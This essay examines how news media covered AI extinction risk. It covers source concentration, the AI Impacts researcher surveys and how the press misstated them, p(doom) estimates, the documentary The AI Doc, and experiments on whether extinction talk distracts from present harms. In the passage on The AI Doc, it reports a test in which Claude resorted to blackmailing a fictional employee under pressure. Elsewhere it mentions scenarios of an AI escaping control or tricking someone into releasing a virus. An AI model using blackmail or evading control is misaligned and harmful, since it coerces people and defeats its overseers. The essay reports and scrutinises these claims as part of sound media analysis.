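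Horváthová then analysed five articles closely, from the Daily Mail, the Independent, the Guardian, the Times and the Herald in Scotland. She found that they often cited Musk, Altman and Hinton, and tended to treat academics and technology executives as a single group of "experts". All the sources were men from rich countries. One of the few women in the articles was there because someone had misused her picture.

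Five articles can't show how common a pattern is, though they can illustrate it. Horváthová chose them to show a range of approaches, and one was a Guardian essay by a novelist who dismissed talk of extinction as silly. She also says that she opposes the focus on distant futures and chose the subject because she noticed that focus in the news. A researcher with other views might have picked different articles or read the same ones more kindly.

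Larger counts of AI coverage in general also find that a few people receive much of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the commercial media monitor CARMA, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Among AI leaders, Altman received 33% of the coverage, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, 13%, and Amodei 4%. Amodei's warnings about danger were already well known, but they evidently didn't guarantee him much coverage. The figures don't show how much of Altman's or Musk's coverage concerned danger.

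The press relied on a narrow group of academics well before ChatGPT. Brennen and colleagues found that ten scholars received 70% of the attention and that women made up only 6% of the experts in their sample. Ryazanov and colleagues, who summarise that study, also describe research on 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. When a few reporters call a few experts, readers may see the same opinion many times and take it for wide agreement.

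ChatGPT's launch probably made executives and politicians more prominent in AI coverage. In the Ryazanov study, language that reports what someone said grew by more than a third as a share of all frames, and language about leaders, such as "CEO" or "president", grew by about 70%. The researchers did not record who was speaking, so their conclusion that industry and government gained influence over the debate is an inference.

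Relying on industry sources usually makes coverage more positive. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found a more positive tone when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own AI tools. This complicates Bender's complaint that newsrooms are too quick to believe insiders. Insiders in everyday AI news are mostly promoting something, while some of the same people warn of danger in extinction stories. A newsroom that depended on them could exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers.

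### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count that covers September 2026. The most recent count, CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), examined 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets between January and June. It looked more closely at topics including military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives. Its sample ends before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and more than two months before Coxon resigned.

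Other recent studies mostly examine whether coverage is too enthusiastic. Vicsek and colleagues found that the three American dailies were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their reporting more nuanced and critical than earlier accounts had assumed.

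In Denmark, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles as positive. But its researchers selected articles about AI in companies, which would have excluded most stories about extinction.

The counts up to late 2024 give little support to the claim that extinction dominated AI news, though they can't show how much coverage it deserved.

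Hiltzik was writing about a few weeks in 2026, and he could easily be right about them. Extinction could average a small share of AI news over nearly three years and still lead the news for a week. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, another team that studied English-language news about generative AI found that coverage spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

### Why a small share can feel large

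All these counts give each article the same weight. Time's "The End of Humanity" cover story would count the same as a report on a new office chatbot that mentioned extinction in its last paragraph. The studies don't adjust for whether a story appeared on the front page, how long it stayed at the top of a website or how many people read it.

Ryazanov and colleagues also discarded 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates, almost a third of what they had retrieved. Some were probably the same page retrieved under two search terms, but news sites also republish one another's stories and reissue their own under new headlines. Removing the copies makes sense for studying what journalists write, but is less suitable for studying what readers see, because a reader may see the same warning on several websites.

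Paywalls keep some of the most influential coverage out of these studies. The Ryazanov study excluded subscription sites, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they identified in their 27-country study, partly because of paywalls. A count of free websites could therefore include other outlets' stories about Harari's essay and Hinton's resignation but miss the New York Times originals.

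Broadcasting and social media are largely missing too. Newspaper archives are much easier to search by keyword than years of television, and posts on X don't count as news articles. A count of written news from September 2026 would not reflect the huge audience for Coxon's thread, and would pick up Hinton's *Newsnight* interview only through articles about it.

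## Do reporters test the claims they pass on?

Article counts don't show whether reporters questioned their sources' claims. Critics complain that reporters treat a job at an AI laboratory as evidence of expertise about the future, print p(doom) figures without saying how anyone reached them, and mention sceptics only late in the article. All three happened in coverage of Coxon's resignation, though some outlets did much better.

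### What laboratory staff can know

Small errors in a summary made one employee's opinion look weightier than it was. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly credited the 10% figure to Evan Hubinger and applied it to the next ten years. The summary above the article credited it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gave the period as "this decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, explaining that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from today's models low.

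International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* grouped people with very different qualifications, including Yoshua Bengio and Coxon. Both know a lot about AI, but Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of the evidence on AI's risks. Coxon had spent three years training models and has not led a review of that kind.

The day after Coxon's posts, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is not quite the extinction warning in the headline. Axios quoted Christiano as saying that "most people could die" after such a loss of control, which is also short of extinction.

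Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* is an example of better testing. The reporter asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares thought it might create its own organisms in an automated laboratory.

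The article gave sceptics a prominent place. Before presenting either scenario, it included an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins everything. Xing's objection shows readers which step the two sides disagree about, though it doesn't prove that a far more capable system would fail.

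### Figures without workings

Axios listed estimates from Hubinger, Hinton, Musk and Amodei without explaining how any of them reached his number, and it quoted no sceptics. It did explain that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear the figure as they would an engineer's estimate of the odds of a plane crash, which is normally based on records of past flights.

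Academic writing can have the same fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates of the probability of "doom", from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, and cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI among its sources. It acknowledges that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another catastrophe, but still puts the figures in one list. It gives no more explanation for LeCun's low figure than for the high ones.

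For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a much more precise question in May and June 2026, about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid, with AI matching or passing the best humans by 2030.

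Hubinger gave a similar percentage for a far worse outcome over a much shorter time, so his estimate implied a much higher risk than the panel's. A reporter who left out the definition, the date and the condition could easily make the two look like the same finding.

Bloomberg used the institute's forecasts in an article that Insider.gr summarised in Greek. The article's best answer to whether AI will kill us all was that nobody knows. Its second-best answer was that AI probably won't, but the odds are still worryingly high.

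### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known statistic about extinction risk comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Writers usually said that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Harari, Harris and Raskin used the statistic in their March 2023 New York Times essay to support their comparison of AI to an aircraft that might crash. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, cited it in Time.

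AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, in 2021. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, some without finishing. To keep the survey short, the team gave many questions only to randomly chosen groups.

For one question, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Almost half the respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

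Two smaller groups answered more direct questions about extinction. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Neither question had a time frame.

In October 2023 the team repeated the survey on a larger scale, adding a question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. They wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, around 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both surveys.

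| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | not reported |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Same outcome, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | about half |
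| Same outcome, from failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Same outcome within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The popular version of the claim combined the number of respondents to the whole survey with the result from its most alarming question. Only 162 people answered that question, which was about control, and Melanie Mitchell pointed out that 81 of them put the risk at 10% or more. Harris also left out disempowerment when he tweeted that half of the researchers saw a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES".

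The difference between the two medians is also smaller than it looks. Failure to control AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet it had the higher median in both years. AI Impacts suggested that this was chance, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one. In 2023, the shares who gave at least 10% were 47% and 51%, close enough for chance to explain the gap. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

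### The criticism and the reply

Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the popular claim false in an April 2023 Techdirt article and asked the New York Times and Time for corrections. The article's title, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, refers to a video presentation by Harris and Raskin that mentioned the survey three times. Weiss-Blatt objected to the survey's small groups, vague wording and lack of a deadline, and said it was no coincidence that it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

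Weiss-Blatt also objected to the people behind the survey, comparing them to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Their funders had an interest in existential risk, and Katja Grace, who led the work, had written that AI seemed "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". A researcher's beliefs are a good reason to check a survey's wording and sampling, but they don't show that the answers are wrong.

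Grace answered the common criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, without naming Weiss-Blatt. She explained that respondents had not skipped the extinction questions in large numbers. The team had randomly assigned different versions, so each version went to only some of them. In 2023, more than nine in ten respondents answered one of the three direct questions, and about as many answered the broader question. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

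The reply about random groups is sound. If 162 people are randomly selected from 738, the share of them giving at least 10% will usually be within about eight percentage points of the share among all 738. But Grace was mainly defending the 2023 survey. In 2022, only 311 people answered either of the direct extinction questions, so Weiss-Blatt was right that the "over 700" in the popular claim was misleading.

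Random assignment also can't correct for who chose to take the survey. Grace's invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered payment to attract people who weren't especially worried. Even so, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Two cases aren't enough to show how much self-selection affected the results, and the magazine made a stronger claim in its headline than in its subheading, where it wrote only that the survey "may have been biased".

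A survey's result can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

Grace answered the complaint about peer review by pointing out that a journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey. The same journal published the 2022 and 2023 results in October 2025. She also said there was little reason to please donors, because money for such work was easy to find and much of it went to respondents.

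She also admitted that experts' predictions changed with the wording of the questions, and that many respondents may have had disasters other than literal extinction in mind. In another study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her survey's 5%, because someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0 or 1. The effect is still a good reason not to treat the second digit of anyone's p(doom) as meaningful.

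### Which headlines the data allow

A fair headline from the 2023 survey would be "Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance of human extinction or similar disaster". "Half of researchers see at least a 10% chance" would also be fair for the control question, if the story gave the full outcome and said that "half" meant half of those who answered. "Scientists say AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" would not be fair, because the researchers disagreed widely and the question wasn't only about death.

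IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that experts had given an "average estimate" of 5%. That figure was the median. The mean was 16.2%, because a few very high answers pull a mean up. An outlet that wanted a frightening number could have accurately reported the mean as the average, so reporters should specify which average they use.

The same data support much calmer headlines. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. About 55% said other people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is consistent with believing that the public misunderstands AI.

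Sceptics have also read too much into surveys. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, while the most common answers were malicious use, at 11%, and misuse, at 10%. Responsible AI UK used the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

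The question can't support that conclusion, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation. The coders also put worries about aligning or controlling AI, another 4% of answers, in a separate category.

The sample also has problems. The team invited 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. One of the researchers, Jack Stilgoe, is a critic of the focus on existential risk, so this survey deserves the same scrutiny that Weiss-Blatt gave Grace's team.

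Small surveys can produce alarming headlines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article from 2026, reported in its headline that researchers were warning of AI's greatest risk and that almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed down. The figure came from a survey of 103 people by the news site Cybernews. The article gave the sample size at once, but even a random sample that small could be wrong by about ten percentage points.

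### "The AI Doc" and the problem of balance

The documentary *The AI Doc*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people on all sides whether he should be afraid. Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Connor Leahy speak about catastrophe, while Bender, Gebru and Karen Hao discuss present harms. Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon speak enthusiastically about AI. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei represent the companies.

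Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. She complained that it put the pioneering computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also objected that it began with the most frightening predictions and did not tell viewers that Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes on data centres or that Leahy wanted a 20-year pause. She criticised it, too, for presenting Harris as standing between the camps. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging about existential risk.

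Her point about disclosure is strong. The producers became interested after Harris approached them and they saw his presentation with Raskin, the one that had misused the survey. The film ends by directing viewers to a campaign website, so they had good reason to know who was behind the campaign.

The comparison between Li and Yudkowsky is less convincing. Yudkowsky lacks Li's academic career in computer science, but he co-founded an AI research institute, which Weiss-Blatt's introduction leaves out. The surveys also suggest that many published researchers share his concern, though very few share his near certainty. A director who followed the surveys would include more people who think extinction is possible but unlikely.

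Weiss-Blatt also checked three of the film's factual claims. In one, the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish says that Anthropic's Claude learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. She replied that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure before it resorted to blackmail. Viewers needed to know that, although designing a test that pushes a model toward blackmail differs from telling it to commit blackmail.

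Leahy says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answered with a list of laws on subjects such as discrimination and consumer protection. Those laws do apply to AI, but mostly to how companies use it, while Leahy was talking about developing it.

The third claim came from Hao, a critic of AI's present harms, who warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Hao had corrected a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. An error that large should have prompted the filmmakers to check her claim. They evidently checked claims about present harms no more carefully than claims about the future.

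Roher had a more personal aim, describing the film in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* as a "first date" with AI, a chance to hear from both boosters and critics. He calls himself an "apocaloptimist", someone who "refuses the binary" between AI ending the world and saving it, as he put it in Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026). Harris, on a podcast from his Center for Humane Technology, praised the film for including 40 voices.

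Reviewers generally admired the film's energy and access, but several wanted harder questions. One, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, said Roher's willingness to accept whatever his speakers told him left the film "toothless". Another thought its first half was like a long advertisement for AI because it challenged extreme claims so little. Mullen, in *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, was kinder and found the film pragmatic and fair about the need for ethical development.

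The reviewers who wanted more pushback identified the main problem: viewers can hear from forty speakers without hearing any of their opinions tested. Roher would have done more for balance by asking Ladish how the blackmail experiment worked, or Hao how much water data centres use, than by adding another speaker.

### What advocates say in reply

Advocates can answer that nobody, including sceptics, has a track record of predicting extinction. Hinton acknowledged this on *Newsnight*. Grace argues that governments must make decisions about AI anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a reason for reporters to present expert estimates as guesses and include their range.

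Forecasters can still build a track record on nearer-term questions. In October 2023, Grace's respondents generally expected AI to take more than ten years to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. El Louadi's point from November 2025, that people still made the major design advances, is also dated.

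Other sceptical views from the period have not been disproved. In a survey that accompanied a 2025 report by a leading AI association, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that there were 475 respondents, mostly academics. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed, but 52% said it still required a fundamental breakthrough. A reporter should therefore check each sceptic's claims separately, and a failed forecast about mathematics isn't evidence that AI will kill everyone.

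Advocates also point out that many of the people warning are leading scientists. In July 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported they had "begged" the American government to slow AI down. The passages it quoted are milder, saying society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. Reporters who cite eminent people should at least report their requests accurately.

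Expertise in fields other than AI also bears on extinction risk. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and experts in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%. The groups were small, but this is some evidence that people who know about weapons also take the danger seriously. Skilled general forecasters gave 0.38%, so the estimate still depends heavily on which experts are asked.

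### Rules for reporters, and one headline

Weiss-Blatt's advice in Freethink mirrors her complaints about the coverage. It includes not describing AI as if it were human and confronting advocates with their earlier statements. Confronting sceptics and chief executives with theirs would be just as useful.

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism, drawn from more than 50 news articles. They warned against treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral, ignoring conflicts of interest, making unjustified claims about future progress and reporting performance figures without their uncertainty. They also criticised articles that attribute the limits of AI only to "sceptics". Most of their examples oversold AI, but the checklist also applies to frightening claims.

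Tom's Hardware ran the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The rest of the headline gives the period as the next 10 years, credits the figure to an "Anthropic safety researcher" and adds Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. It names the right kind of source and gets the period right, which the Irish Times did not.

Its main weakness is that it puts the number first, like a measurement, and doesn't make clear that the number is one man's opinion. Hubinger's job is relevant, but it also ties him to a company with a stake in how people see AI. Under the checklist, the reporter would mention both.

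The advice about human language is harder to follow. The headline "AI could kill all humans" presents AI as the one acting, but that is what Hubinger fears. Changing the headline to "people could misuse AI" would make it less dramatic but misstate his fear. The advice works better for a reporter's own descriptions of present systems than for an advocate's prediction.

A better headline would be "Anthropic safety researcher's personal estimate: more than 10% chance AI kills everyone within ten years". The story could say near the top how he reached the figure, or that he hadn't explained it. It could add that he considers today's models low-risk, and that the 2023 survey found a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment over a century. The next paragraph could give a specific objection from a sceptic such as Xing to how extinction would happen.

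## Is extinction a distraction from the harms AI does now?

Some critics think even an accurate story about extinction does damage if it takes the place of one about harm AI is already doing. Zachary Lipton made this complaint before ChatGPT existed. Its best-known versions date from the summer of 2023, soon after the extinction statement, and several critics repeated it in September 2026.

### The charge

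In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who disagrees with the editorial, quotes its main claims in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also warned that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

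Two months later Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. Among the harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscience to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and asked policymakers to rely on research into harms that people can document.

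The distraction hypothesis can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that newsrooms give them less space, or that governments and funders give them less time and money. Any of these could happen without the others. Hanna, Bender and *Nature*'s editors were mostly concerned about regulation, but the best experiment is about public worry.

If extinction by AI is "imaginary", any attention it gets is wasted, whether or not it draws attention away from present harms. Much of the argument about distraction is therefore about how big the risk is.

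### What five headlines did to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them later to fit the results.

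Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short introductions, each group on a different subject: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in people's answers would come from the subject rather than the writing.

In the first experiment, participants rated how far AI was capable of causing various outcomes. The wording mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in May the researchers asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

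The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
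| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
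| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted p-values are higher to account for the number of tests.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were increases, though only one of those passed the stricter test.

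The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact. Its adjusted p-value just missed the cut-off. The June result should be more reliable, because more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Judging by its p-value, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. But everyone in the June experiment was American, so it doesn't rule out that such headlines make British readers take present harms less seriously.

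Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. Some may have been thinking of disasters that most people would survive.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children were better at moving people to act than messages about existential risk. Extinction warnings had a limited effect, so they are unlikely to use up people's capacity for concern about the harms AI does now.

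Still, reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from living through a month like September 2026. Repeated warnings might make people numb, or convince them that biased software is trivial by comparison. The researchers also chose what each group read, so the experiments can't show what editors leave out when they run an extinction story, or what legislators neglect after reading one. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions.

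People can also pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but remained as worried about it. If the same is true of AI, people could read and talk less about deepfakes without worrying about them less, and an experiment that measures worry would miss the change. However, the pandemic disrupted almost everyone's daily life, which news about extinction has never done.

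### Space in the news

Nancy Jecker and her fellow ethicists partly blame newsrooms. According to the University of Washington's summary of their paper, they fault reporters for inviting forecasts of distant disaster. Jecker suggests that outlets are tempted to emphasise these forecasts to get clicks.

Counts of news stories give no sign that extinction crowded out the harms critics mention most. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2024. Discrimination appeared in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6%, deception and manipulation (especially in politics) in 18.5%, and economic harms such as lost jobs in 25.3%.

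Critics worried about pollution have a better case. Existential risk had a small share of the coverage, but roughly 1,180 articles mentioned it, compared with only about 300 that mentioned environmental damage. If editors had replaced all 1,180 with articles about the environment, environmental coverage would have grown about fivefold.

But there is no evidence that editors would have made that swap. The amount of space for AI news also isn't fixed. On the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, the number of AI articles a month rose more than sixfold after ChatGPT's launch, and talk of other dangers grew faster than talk of existential danger. An extinction story may have displaced a story about a new phone, or no story at all. A better test would be whether stories about discrimination or pollution become rarer in the weeks when extinction leads the news.

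### Legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as a chain of causes. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for that future, all of which distracts from present harms. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

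They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also doubted that companies would deliberately spread fear to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and politicians usually want more regulation. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent loss of control.

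One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The affiliation is relevant, but readers can check the reasoning themselves, and some of it is weak. To show that politicians still deal with present harms, the paper cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That is true of Newsom, but the legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill he vetoed.

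Other advocates say that the two kinds of work help each other. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay by Brauner and Chan for Time, argued that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible for measures such as outside audits, which can test for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, but less so for a law against fake pornography.

The record is clearer in American states, which enacted 144 laws on AI in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState.ai. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, while two, in California and New York, dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. The mix of bills was similar. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), AI safety made up 5.4% of the bills and frontier or foundation models another 2.9%, compared with 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health.

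The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028.

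Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, the kind of harm that Hanna and Bender wanted governments to put first. In Colorado, for example, legislators greatly narrowed a law they had passed in 2024. But Babwah Brennen doesn't attribute the collapse to talk of extinction. The outside pressure he describes came from the Trump administration, which was trying to limit state regulation of AI and also opposed state laws on advanced models.

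The number of laws passed doesn't measure how much time legislators spent on each issue. One fight over an AI safety bill may take more hours than a dozen uncontroversial laws on deepfakes.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Present harms were on the agenda, with one hearing about journalism and another about election deepfakes. But Leach found that witnesses and senators kept turning from these harms to claims that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it couldn't be stopped, and that America needed to stay ahead of other countries. Senators often repeated the industry's hopes, such as curing cancer, without the cautions witnesses had attached.

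Leach's account partly supports the critics, since it suggests that something distracted senators from present harms. But she identifies the main causes as promises and national rivalry, not fear of extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but didn't expect anyone to pause its development. Leach looked for the dominant beliefs about AI and did not time each topic, so her study can't show how much of the hearings concerned extinction.

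The strongest example of extinction taking up officials' time is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is reasonable, but deepfakes and disinformation cross borders too. Days before the summit, President Joe Biden had issued an order on AI that covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, so the American government could address several dangers at once.

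That order helped change the mind of Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the fast.ai reply to the extinction statement (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). He later said publicly that he had been wrong to think extinction risk distracts individuals, or the groups that lobby governments, from AI's current harms. He pointed out that the AI safety and AI ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

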